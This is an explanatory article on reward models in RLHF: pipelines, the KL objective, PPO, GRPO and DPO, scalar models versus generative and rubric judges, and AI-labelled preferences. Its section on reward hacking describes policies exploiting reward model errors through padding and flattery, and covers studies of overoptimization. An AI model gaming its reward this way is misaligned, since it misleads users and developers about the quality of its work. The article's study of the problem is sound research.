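# How the format of reward models shapes the later stages of RLHF pipelines

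## What does a reward model do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own answers, instead of on finished texts to imitate. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or define one in code, such as summarising a text, giving advice or writing a short story. The training algorithm needs a judgement on every answer the model produces, and people are too slow and too expensive to provide them all, so a second model, the reward model, judges the answers in their place. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for anything that maps situations to actions. In RLHF, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer.

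In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, as when a game engine keeps score. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes the reward model as taking the environment's place, except that developers build it from preference data. Training therefore optimizes for the reward model's scores even where they are mistaken.

### One prompt through the pipeline

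OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard RLHF recipe in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) includes among its sample prompts a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Before training a reward model, the developers used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on a training set of about 13,000 prompts, teaching it to imitate demonstration answers written by labellers. The fine-tuned model can already write such a story. The policy starts as this model, and a frozen copy serves as the reference for measuring how far the policy later moves.

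Next, the model samples several stories for the same prompt and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers at a time because a single ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to thirty-six for nine. Each comparison records only which answer ranked higher. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues then trained the reward model on these comparisons. They took the fine-tuned language model, removed the layer that turns its internal state into words, and had it output one number for a prompt and an answer. Training pushes the preferred answer's number above the rejected answer's, using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between the two numbers determines the probability of the preference. Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate the reward model can be. The labellers agreed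 with each other only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with about 70% accuracy.

The policy then writes new responses, which the reward model scores in place of human labellers. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less so. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Labellers then evaluated the trained models. On prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training, they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, train a new reward model and repeat the process.

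*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives this sequence as the classic pipeline. For reasoning tasks, it replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct, but no such program exists for stories about bears.

### Where else a reward model can act

A reward model is best known for supplying the reward during RLHF training, but it can also be used at other points in the pipeline, and one model may serve at several of them.

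A reward model can label the preference data. A language model reads two stories in place of a person and picks the better one, and the resulting pairs train a policy or another reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) traces the practice to a 2022 assistant trained with harmlessness labels from a language model and helpfulness labels from people.

Developers can also use a reward model to select outputs. In best-of-n sampling, a developer keeps the highest-scoring of, say, sixteen stories, either to show to the user or to use as training data. Developers can use the same score to choose between checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. Ouyang and colleagues chose their supervised starting model this way. They also used the reward score to choose the instructions for the GPT-3 baseline, after two of them had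 each spent an hour looking for good ones.

Finally, a reward model can evaluate the finished policy in place of human raters. Using the same model for training and evaluation is risky, because a policy that has learned to score highly with that model will probably score highly in the evaluation too, even if its responses are not good. To reduce this risk, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used Google's PaLM 2 as the labeller during training and a different model, Gemini Pro, for automatic evaluation.

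### The objective

Policy optimisation looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is an answer that the policy samples for it. π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to that answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the frozen supervised model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on answers the reference would rarely give. The positive number β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference to write a particular story, the penalty lowers that story's reward by β × ln 10, or about 2.3β.

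Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it saw in training, so the policy should stay near them; and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. They also state the exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal policy is thus the reference policy, reweighted towards high scores. With β at 0.1, a story that scores 0.2 above another gains a factor of e², about 7.4, in relative odds. An answer to which the reference gives zero probability stays at zero however high its score, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. And adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because Z(x) absorbs it. A reward model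 does not have to get the absolute quality of a bear story right, only how much better it is than the other stories the policy might have written.

Some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty. However, that paper trains models to solve mathematical problems with tools, and its reward comes from a rule-based verifier rather than a learned model of human preferences.

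### How three algorithms use the feedback

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a number for every answer. The policy writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reward model normally gives the whole answer a single score, which PPO assigns to the last token. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward to expect from there on. PPO uses the scores and these estimates to compute an advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. A positive advantage makes the tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less so. PPO also clips each update, so that once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its old value, pushing it further in the same direction brings no gain. The KL penalty is subtracted from the reward at each token. This whole process takes a lot of computation.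 *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one gets a score.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each answer with the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. The policy samples a group of G answers, the reward model scores them all, and answer i gets the advantage

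A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer shares this advantage, and the KL penalty moves out of the reward into a separate term of the objective. Suppose four stories score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first story gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 6 produce exactly the same advantages, since the division removes the scale. Four equal scores produce no advantage for anyone, and the reward teaches the policy nothing about that prompt. The division has a side effect that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes: prompts where nearly all answers get the same score have a small standard deviation and hence large advantages. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. With a right-or-wrong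 reward, a lone success in such a group earns an advantage of about 7.9, against 1 when half the group succeeds. Its training set held around 144,000 questions, so a single pass would take some nine million scores, which gives an idea of why people cannot do the scoring.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no number, only a winner and a loser. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution above around. If the reward determines the ideal policy, then one can read the reward off the policy: it equals β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt that term cancels, which leaves a loss for each pair of

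−log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

where y_w is the winner, y_l the loser, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reducing the loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measured against the reference. The original method worked from a fixed collection of pairs. In the online version of Guo and colleagues, the current policy writes two fresh answers at each step, a language model picks the winner, and the loss updates the policy. Human raters comparing summaries preferred the online version's to the offline version's in 64% of cases and the reverse in 8%, with the rest tied. A scalar reward model can do the picking just as well, by scoring both answers and taking the higher. Going the other way loses something, because a bare winner carries no information about the size of the gap.

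### Reward hacking, proxy and gold

All three algorithms push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the score is wrong. This can lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward model while real quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists padding and flattery among the familiar forms. The reward used in training is called the proxy, and what the developers want is called the true reward.

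*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) offered the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards only cleaning the attic, so the proxy ranks a robot that cleans the attic above one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen. The paper proves that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, or if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. By this standard practically every reward model is hackable, so the definition cannot separate good ones from bad. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as optimisation that leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the base policy had. This is more useful for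 spotting disasters, but it doesn't cover a policy whose true reward rises, peaks and then falls by half of what it gained.

Catching the milder cases requires tracking true quality throughout training, but asking people at every step would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, called it the "gold" model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. In these runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score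 for a given amount of drift from the initial policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The design's weakness is that the gold model has errors of its own, so a policy could score well on it without producing outputs that people prefer. Both experiments also used proxies that output a single number, so neither tests other kinds of proxy.

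### Two formats

A scalar reward model is a language model with its text output layer replaced by one that produces a single number per answer. A generative judge is a language model that writes its assessment as text, such as "A", "Yes" or "7", sometimes after reasoning.

A scalar reward model and a generative judge could rank a pair of bear stories identically and still train different policies. A judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 10 will give GRPO ties where a scalar model would have found a small difference. Early in 2024, Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* called the gradations of a scalar reward "a huge performance win", but expected generative reward models to become just as good or better in the long run. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards from an AI labeller agreed with people more often than AI preferences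 did, so the coarseness may come more from the question the judge is asked than from the judge itself. The formats probably also make different errors, in which case a policy optimised for a long time will learn to exploit different errors under each.

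## What formats can a reward model take?

A reward model's format combines four choices made by its developers: whether it outputs a number or text, whether it writes out reasoning before its verdict, whether it reads one answer at a time, a pair or a larger group, and whether it works from written criteria or from a general sense of quality learned from examples. Surveys usually track fewer of these choices. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) sorts reward models by output and by whether they judge answers singly or in pairs, and uses the common label "discriminative" for those that output a number.

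### How the choices combine

InstructGPT's reward model outputs a number, without reasoning, for one answer at a time, and its criteria are implicit in the labellers' rankings. The best-known judge prompt instead instructs a language model to compare two answers on listed qualities, including helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, explain its view briefly, and finish with "A", "B", or "C" for a tie. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints this prompt, which comes from a chat evaluation called MT-Bench.

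Developers have built many mixtures of the two. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a scalar model that reads a group of answers together and outputs a number for each. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a prompt, an answer and one written criterion, and a trained score layer outputs the probability that the answer meets the criterion. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a model "semi-scalar" if it writes a critique and then passes it to a score layer, which outputs a number. The four choices allow 24 combinations, counting one answer, a pair and a group separately.

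The case for written criteria is that people like answers for different reasons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that the top-voted comment on some forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. A reward model trained only on votes has to infer the mix of reasons. They therefore used a language model to extract yes-or-no principles, such as "clarity" or "avoidance of repetition", from human annotators' written feedback. Reward models trained on these principles take the principle as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. The extraction produced 1.2 million principles, but only about 100,000 remained after filtering, mainly because Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar one. The filter was deliberately strict, but the size of the cut suggests that annotators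 often judge the same answer by different criteria.

### The scalar reward model, step by step

A language model turns the text it reads into a hidden state at each token, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. To predict the next token, it multiplies the latest hidden state by a large matrix with one row for each entry in its vocabulary, which gives every possible next token a score. A scalar reward model has a single row in place of that matrix. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the reward as

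r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the hidden state after the prompt x and the answer y, u is the new row, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

The training data contains no target for this number, only the labellers' preferences between answers. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects the two. It gives each answer a positive strength p and assumes that

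P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, allows scores of any size, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." If a scalar model gives A a score of 1.9 and B a score of 1.2, the difference is 0.7, and the probability that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.7), or about 0.67.

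Training adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. If the labeller preferred A, the loss is 0.40. If the labeller preferred B, it is 1.10. The loss pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to the probability the model had given to the wrong outcome, so the surprising label (B) pulls twice as hard as the expected one, 0.67 against 0.33. Once the model has the preferred answer ahead by 3 points, the force falls to 0.05 and the pair has little left to teach. Developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

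The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.9 and 101.2 would give the same probability, loss and update as scores of 1.9 and 1.2. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so training never compares an answer about sea animals with one about tax law. Wang and colleagues give the example of a score of −14.5, which could belong to the best answer to its prompt or the worst. This matters little for policy optimisation, which also depends only on score differences within a prompt. The lack of a zero point is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a fixed threshold, for example to discard all training answers that score below it.

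The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that answers can be put in a single order. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. Human data contains such cycles. When Yang and colleagues merged about 94,000 crowdsourced comparisons of answers about videos, they had to remove about 22% of the links between answers to get a consistent ranking. Mahan and colleagues consider it an advantage that pairwise judges don't need a single order. This makes the judges more faithful to inconsistent preferences, but if the inconsistency is only noise, imposing an order may help.

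Two variations change the training data. Where answers are plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics, developers can train the score layer to classify each answer separately, with no need for pairs. The output is then an estimated probability of being correct, which does have a meaning across prompts. With a group of answers in which one is marked best, Yang and colleagues use the loss

−log( e^(r_best) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_N)) )

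which for two answers is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss. Their model reads the answers one after another, so each score can depend on the answers before it but not on those after it, and they shuffle the order during training to keep the model from favouring a position. Reading the answers together raised average accuracy on six image and video benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% with one base model. With another the gain was only from 63.0% to 65.1%, and scoring answers separately was better on three of the six.

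### Judging in one word

A generative judge still outputs text, so its developers can train it like any other language model, by showing it the text it should produce. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematics and word-manipulation puzzles. They placed the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after each solution and trained the model to continue with "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for incorrect ones. In the pairwise version of Mahan and colleagues, the model reads two answers, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer's label.

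The word itself is a coarse output, but the model computes a probability for it before writing it. Zhang and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" as the score, so two solutions that would both get a "Yes" can still rank differently. This brings the answer-only judge very close to a scalar model. The judge's vocabulary matrix has a row for "Yes" and a row for "No", and from the definitions above it follows that

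log P(Yes) − log P(No) = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

which has the same form as the scalar reward, with the difference between two vocabulary rows in place of u. What remains different is the starting point and the target. The judge begins with rows that already carry the meaning of "yes" and "no", and it reads an explicit question, whereas a score layer usually starts from nothing. Training on "Yes" and "No" also fixes a level for each answer, and not just a gap between two.

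In experiments, answer-only judges and scalar reward models mostly perform similarly. Zhang and colleagues found their answer-only judge equal to or slightly better than a classifier with a score layer. Mahan and colleagues trained both formats from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same general-purpose preference data, and both agreed with about 73–74% of held-out labels. Razin and colleagues compared both with the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy, which comes from the probability of the answer's own words. The implicit reward depended more on exact wording and often lost accuracy on paraphrased or translated answers, while scalar models and answer-only judges were more robust.

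Xie and colleagues obtained judgements from Qwen3 models of several sizes in three ways: from the word the model wrote, from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and from a score layer on its hidden state. They compared these judgements with GPT-4o's labels for whether answers to science questions met given criteria, using a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. With 1.7 billion parameters, the written word scored 0.44, the probabilities 0.45 and the score layer 0.84. With 8 billion, the scores were 0.61, 0.76 and 0.86. The comparison favours the score layer because it was the only one of the three trained on GPT-4o's labels. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same labels raised the score of its written verdicts to 0.71, still below the score layer's. The hidden states of small models apparently contain more information about an answer's quality than their verdicts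 express.

Keeping the vocabulary also lets the judge learn to solve problems as well as check them. When Zhang and colleagues mixed correct solutions into its training data, its checking improved on every task, although too many solutions made it worse again.

### Teaching a judge to reason

A reasoning judge writes an explanation before giving its verdict, so the verdict depends on the explanation. Training one requires either examples of good reasoning or a method that doesn't need them.

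Zhang and colleagues used distillation, in which one model learns from text that another has written. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write step-by-step checks of solutions to grade-school problems, kept the checks that reached the right verdict, and trained smaller Gemma models on them. This filter is weak, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, even if the reasoning before it is wrong. So they also gave Gemini a correct solution to refer to, which made errors easier to find.

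One example shows what reasoning can add. A customer buys two streaming services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle, and a faulty solution charges $8 for both. The classifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The reasoning judge recalculated the price, found the mistake and gave it 0.0015. This example was hand-picked, and the average gain was much smaller. When the judges chose among 32 solutions for each college mathematics problem, the reasoning judge's choice was right 56.1% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the classifier.

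Training a judge on reasoning it did not produce itself does not always help. Mahan and colleagues first trained their judge on its own reasoning about pairs with a known preference. Training it only on explanations that had led to the right verdict left accuracy almost unchanged, at 67.4% compared with 67.8% for the same model with just a prompt. Using DPO to favour explanations with right verdicts over those with wrong ones raised accuracy to 73.9%, level with the scalar model. On RewardBench, a benchmark with different kinds of prompts, this judge reached 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for the answer-only judge. They also trained a judge on explanations written by a model that already knew the right verdict. It did well on familiar data but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too unlike what the judge would write by itself.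 Liu and colleagues found a related problem in their own judge, which sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques when told the right answer in advance, especially on reasoning tasks.

By 2025 several groups had turned to reinforcement learning, which needs no example explanations. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and the reward depends only on whether the verdict matches a known label. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges with GRPO on 22,000 artificial pairs of answers. For the worse answer in each pair, they either had a language model alter the instruction and answer the altered version, or used a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. *JURIST* (2026) does the same for code, where running each program against test cases shows which candidate is correct. As with filtering, the weakness is that a correct verdict earns full reward even if the reasoning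 behind it is bad.

Pairwise labels can also train a pointwise judge. Whitehouse and colleagues had a judge score the two answers in each pair separately, from 0 to 10, and rewarded it when the preferred answer scored higher. On one benchmark, the pairwise version of the judge changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Order can't affect the pointwise judge, which sees one answer at a time, but it gave both answers the same score in 9% of cases.

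### DeepSeek-GRM and self-written criteria

Liu and colleagues built DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that takes a prompt with any number of answers and writes its own principles for judging them. It then critiques each answer against those principles and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. They call this pointwise because every answer gets its own score, even though the model reads all the answers together.

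In a small initial test, GPT-4o was about as accurate on difficult chat prompts with principles it wrote for itself (75.9%) as without them (76.1%). Keeping only the principles that had led to correct scores raised accuracy to 77.8%. Some gain was expected because the filter used the right answers, but the result was a reason to train the judge to write better principles.

Liu and colleagues trained the judge in two stages. First, they sampled judgements from it, discarded the wrong ones and any prompts it always judged correctly, and trained it on the rest. They then used GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the judge gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. The finished judge averaged 69.9% over four benchmarks, while a version that wrote no principles averaged 67.5%.

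*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses two models. One writes a rubric after reading only the prompt. The other reads the rubric and two answers, reasons about which answer is better, and chooses one. Because the first model never sees the answers, it cannot tailor the criteria to favour one of them, as DeepSeek-GRM could. But its rubric may miss faults that are hard to anticipate without seeing the answers.

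### Voting over several judgements

A scalar model gives a particular answer the same score every time, but a reasoning judge can produce a different explanation on each run, and sometimes a different verdict. Many users suppress this variation by having the judge always pick the most probable next token. Voting instead uses the variation by running the judge several times on the same answers and averaging, summing or counting the results.

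Zhang and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" over 32 explanations. Mahan and colleagues found that using 32 votes added 1.6 percentage points on data like the training data and 3.8 on RewardBench. DeepSeek-GRM sums its scores, which also makes ties rarer because 32 scores out of 10 give a total out of 320, a finer scale.

Liu and colleagues report that voting raised accuracy from 67.9% with one sample to 70.6% with 8 and 71.0% with 32. Voting requires random sampling, which lowers the accuracy of a single run. One run without randomness reached 69.9%, so the real gain from 32 times the computation is 1.1 points. Accuracy rose further, to 72.8%, when a scalar reward model trained to recognise sound critiques rated the 32 judgements and only the top half were counted. For the semi-scalar model, voting over 8 samples added only 0.3 points, as its scores hardly changed even though its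 critiques varied. Voting also cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes nearly every time.

### One prompt, four outputs

The two answers about ocean animals illustrate how much information each format provides. The scalar model outputs 1.9 for "Dolphin and shark" and 1.2 for the longer answer, without explaining either score.

An answer-only judge is given both responses and outputs "A". If its probability for "A" is 0.67, its preference matches the scalar model's, since that probability corresponds to a score difference of 0.7.

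Mahan and colleagues print outputs from their reasoning judge with and without training. In one example, the user asked for two species and answer B named three. The trained judge's output criticized answer A for lacking detail but also identified B's extra species, and the judge chose A. The same model without the training assessed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, praised B several times for its fuller list, and chose B. Both explanations read well, so fluent reasoning does not guarantee a sound verdict. But a developer can see from the second explanation what went wrong, which a score such as 1.2 would not show.

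A rubric judge needs criteria. For this prompt, they might be that the answer names exactly two animals (weight 5), that all of them live in the ocean (weight 3), and that each is a species rather than a larger group (weight 2). Answer A meets the first two but fails the third, because "dolphin" and "shark" each cover many species, so it scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Answer B meets only the second and scores 0.3. The rubric favors A more clearly than the other formats do, but the size of the gap depends on the weights, which the rubric's author chose. The rubric also exposes a fault shared by both answers, which a comparison between them would miss. As Xie and colleagues note, such scores can always be turned into a pairwise preference, but a preference alone does not show which criteria an answer met.

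Later training stages can use any of these outputs, but text must first be converted into a reward. The table uses the same illustrative numbers as above.

| Format | Output for the two answers | Usual training data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 1.9 and 1.2 | Pairs with a preferred answer, or single answers marked right or wrong | InstructGPT |
| Scalar model reading a group | One number per answer, which may depend on the others | Groups with the best answer marked | Yang and colleagues |
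| Answer-only judge | "A", with probability 0.67 | The same labels, written as a word | Mahan and colleagues |
| Reasoning judge | An explanation, then "A" or a score for each answer | Labels plus written explanations, or labels alone with reinforcement learning | Whitehouse and colleagues |
| Rubric judge | Yes or no for each criterion, adding up to 0.8 and 0.3 | Labels for each criterion, or none if a strong model follows a prompt | Xie and colleagues |

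## How does the format change preference labelling?

A scalar reward model starts with an untrained score layer, so it has to learn to score quality entirely from labelled answers. A generative judge can follow written instructions from the start, though labels improve it. Because it can work without labels, it can also produce them, and developers now commonly train scalar models on comparisons that a judge has labelled and no person has read.

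### Which comparisons a scalar model needs

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) traces the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model to two properties, margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the difference between the two answers' true scores. A model that misjudges this difference by less than the margin still ranks the pair correctly, so wider margins allow larger errors.

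Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons pin down the scores that matter later. Suppose labellers compare bear story A with B, and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. Adding ten points to both A and B would leave every training loss unchanged, so the data cannot settle whether A is better than C. A neural network can partly fill the gap, because it scores stories by features they share, but only if the compared pairs differ in those features. The general definition considers any two scoring functions, f and g, that the model could learn:

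λ = min over f, g of E[ (Δf − Δg)² ] / Var( f − g )

Here Δf is the difference between the scores f gives to the two answers in a training pair, and E is the average over training pairs. Var is the variance of f − g across answers to the same test prompt, averaged over prompts. A low λ means two scoring functions can agree on nearly every training pair and still rank the test answers differently.

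Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimated margins is at most C/λ, where C shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. It follows that at most a share C/(k²λ) of the test pairs can have an error larger than k, and so for any k

accuracy ≥ P( |margin| ≥ k ) − C / (k²λ)

In simulations with known true scores, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy was sometimes poor even when connectivity was high. Connectivity dropped when the losing answers were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. A separate score layer was then trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and all four models were tested on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

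| Training comparisons | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins but outperforms both safety-heavy datasets, probably because its comparisons cover more of the test's content. Connectivity doesn't fully explain the results, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but is slightly more accurate. The comparison also includes only four datasets, and the test labels came from another scalar reward model rather than from people.

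Collecting more comparisons does not by itself provide coverage. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and trained scalar models on the 26 million that passed their checks. With an early version of the collection, training on 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their starting model. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

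### What a judge can do with instructions alone

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the choices of Google's PaLM 2 with human choices about which of two summaries was better. When prompted with a one-line question, the model agreed with people 76.1% of the time. With detailed instructions and reasoning before the verdict, agreement rose to 78.0%. People agree with each other on 73–77% of such pairs, but this comparison favours the model because it was tested only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not improve agreement on summaries, and with eight examples it fell to 69.8%.

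A judge that needs no preference labels also has no labelled training set for new inputs to differ from. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) reports that strong reasoning judges perform well on unfamiliar inputs without extra training, while scalar models trained on human preferences perform poorly.

Labelled verdicts make a large difference for weaker models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 52.1% over seven test sets with only a prompt, and 61.6% after reinforcement learning on labelled pairs.

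### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

A judge that can follow instructions can label data for a scalar reward model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) did this for harmlessness. A model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. A second language model then read the conversation and compared the two answers, presented as options (A) and (B), using one of 16 written principles picked at random. One principle asked for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Bai and colleagues mixed these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a scalar reward model on the mixture, and optimised the policy against it.

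Each label was the labeller's probability for each option, and these soft labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the winner. When the labeller reasoned before its verdict, the reasoning usually named the better option, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1 even when the two answers were similarly good. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The limit matters because the Bradley–Terry loss for a target probability q is lowest when the two scores differ by ln( q / (1 − q) ). A target of 0.99 gives a gap of 4.6, while a target of 0.6 gives a gap of only 0.4.

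Crowdworkers rated the resulting policies as more harmless than policies trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the human labellers had followed different instructions from these crowdworkers. The labellers had often rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Part of the advantage may therefore come from better labelling instructions. But this also supports the method, because changing 16 sentences is much easier than collecting the human labels again. When too much training made the policy preachy, with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

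Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly, using RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a term from *Constitutional AI*. The largest PaLM 2 model labelled the same kinds of pairs that people had labelled. The researchers trained a small scalar reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a policy. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with AI labels to those from the supervised starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained with human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%, respectively. Raters judged 88% of the AI-label policy's answers to risky prompts harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the starting model. For summaries, combining both sets of labels was no better than using human labels alone.

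They also tried leaving out the scalar model. In direct RLAIF, the judge reads one answer and rates it from 1 to 10 during policy training. The reward is the average rating under the judge's own probabilities,

s(x, y) = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge, raters preferred the direct version's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. When the same small model labelled pairs for a scalar reward model instead, the figure was 68%. Head to head, raters chose the direct version 60% of the time, or 56% after an adjustment for length.

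Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A scalar model loses something when it learns from the judge's labels, and it goes stale as the policy moves away from the starting policy's answers, on which the scalar model was trained. The small model's poor pairwise labelling may also explain the difference. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs and, in more than half of them, chose the same position after the answers were swapped. Rating one answer at a time avoids this problem, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the scalar model.

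### RM-Distiller: more than a winner

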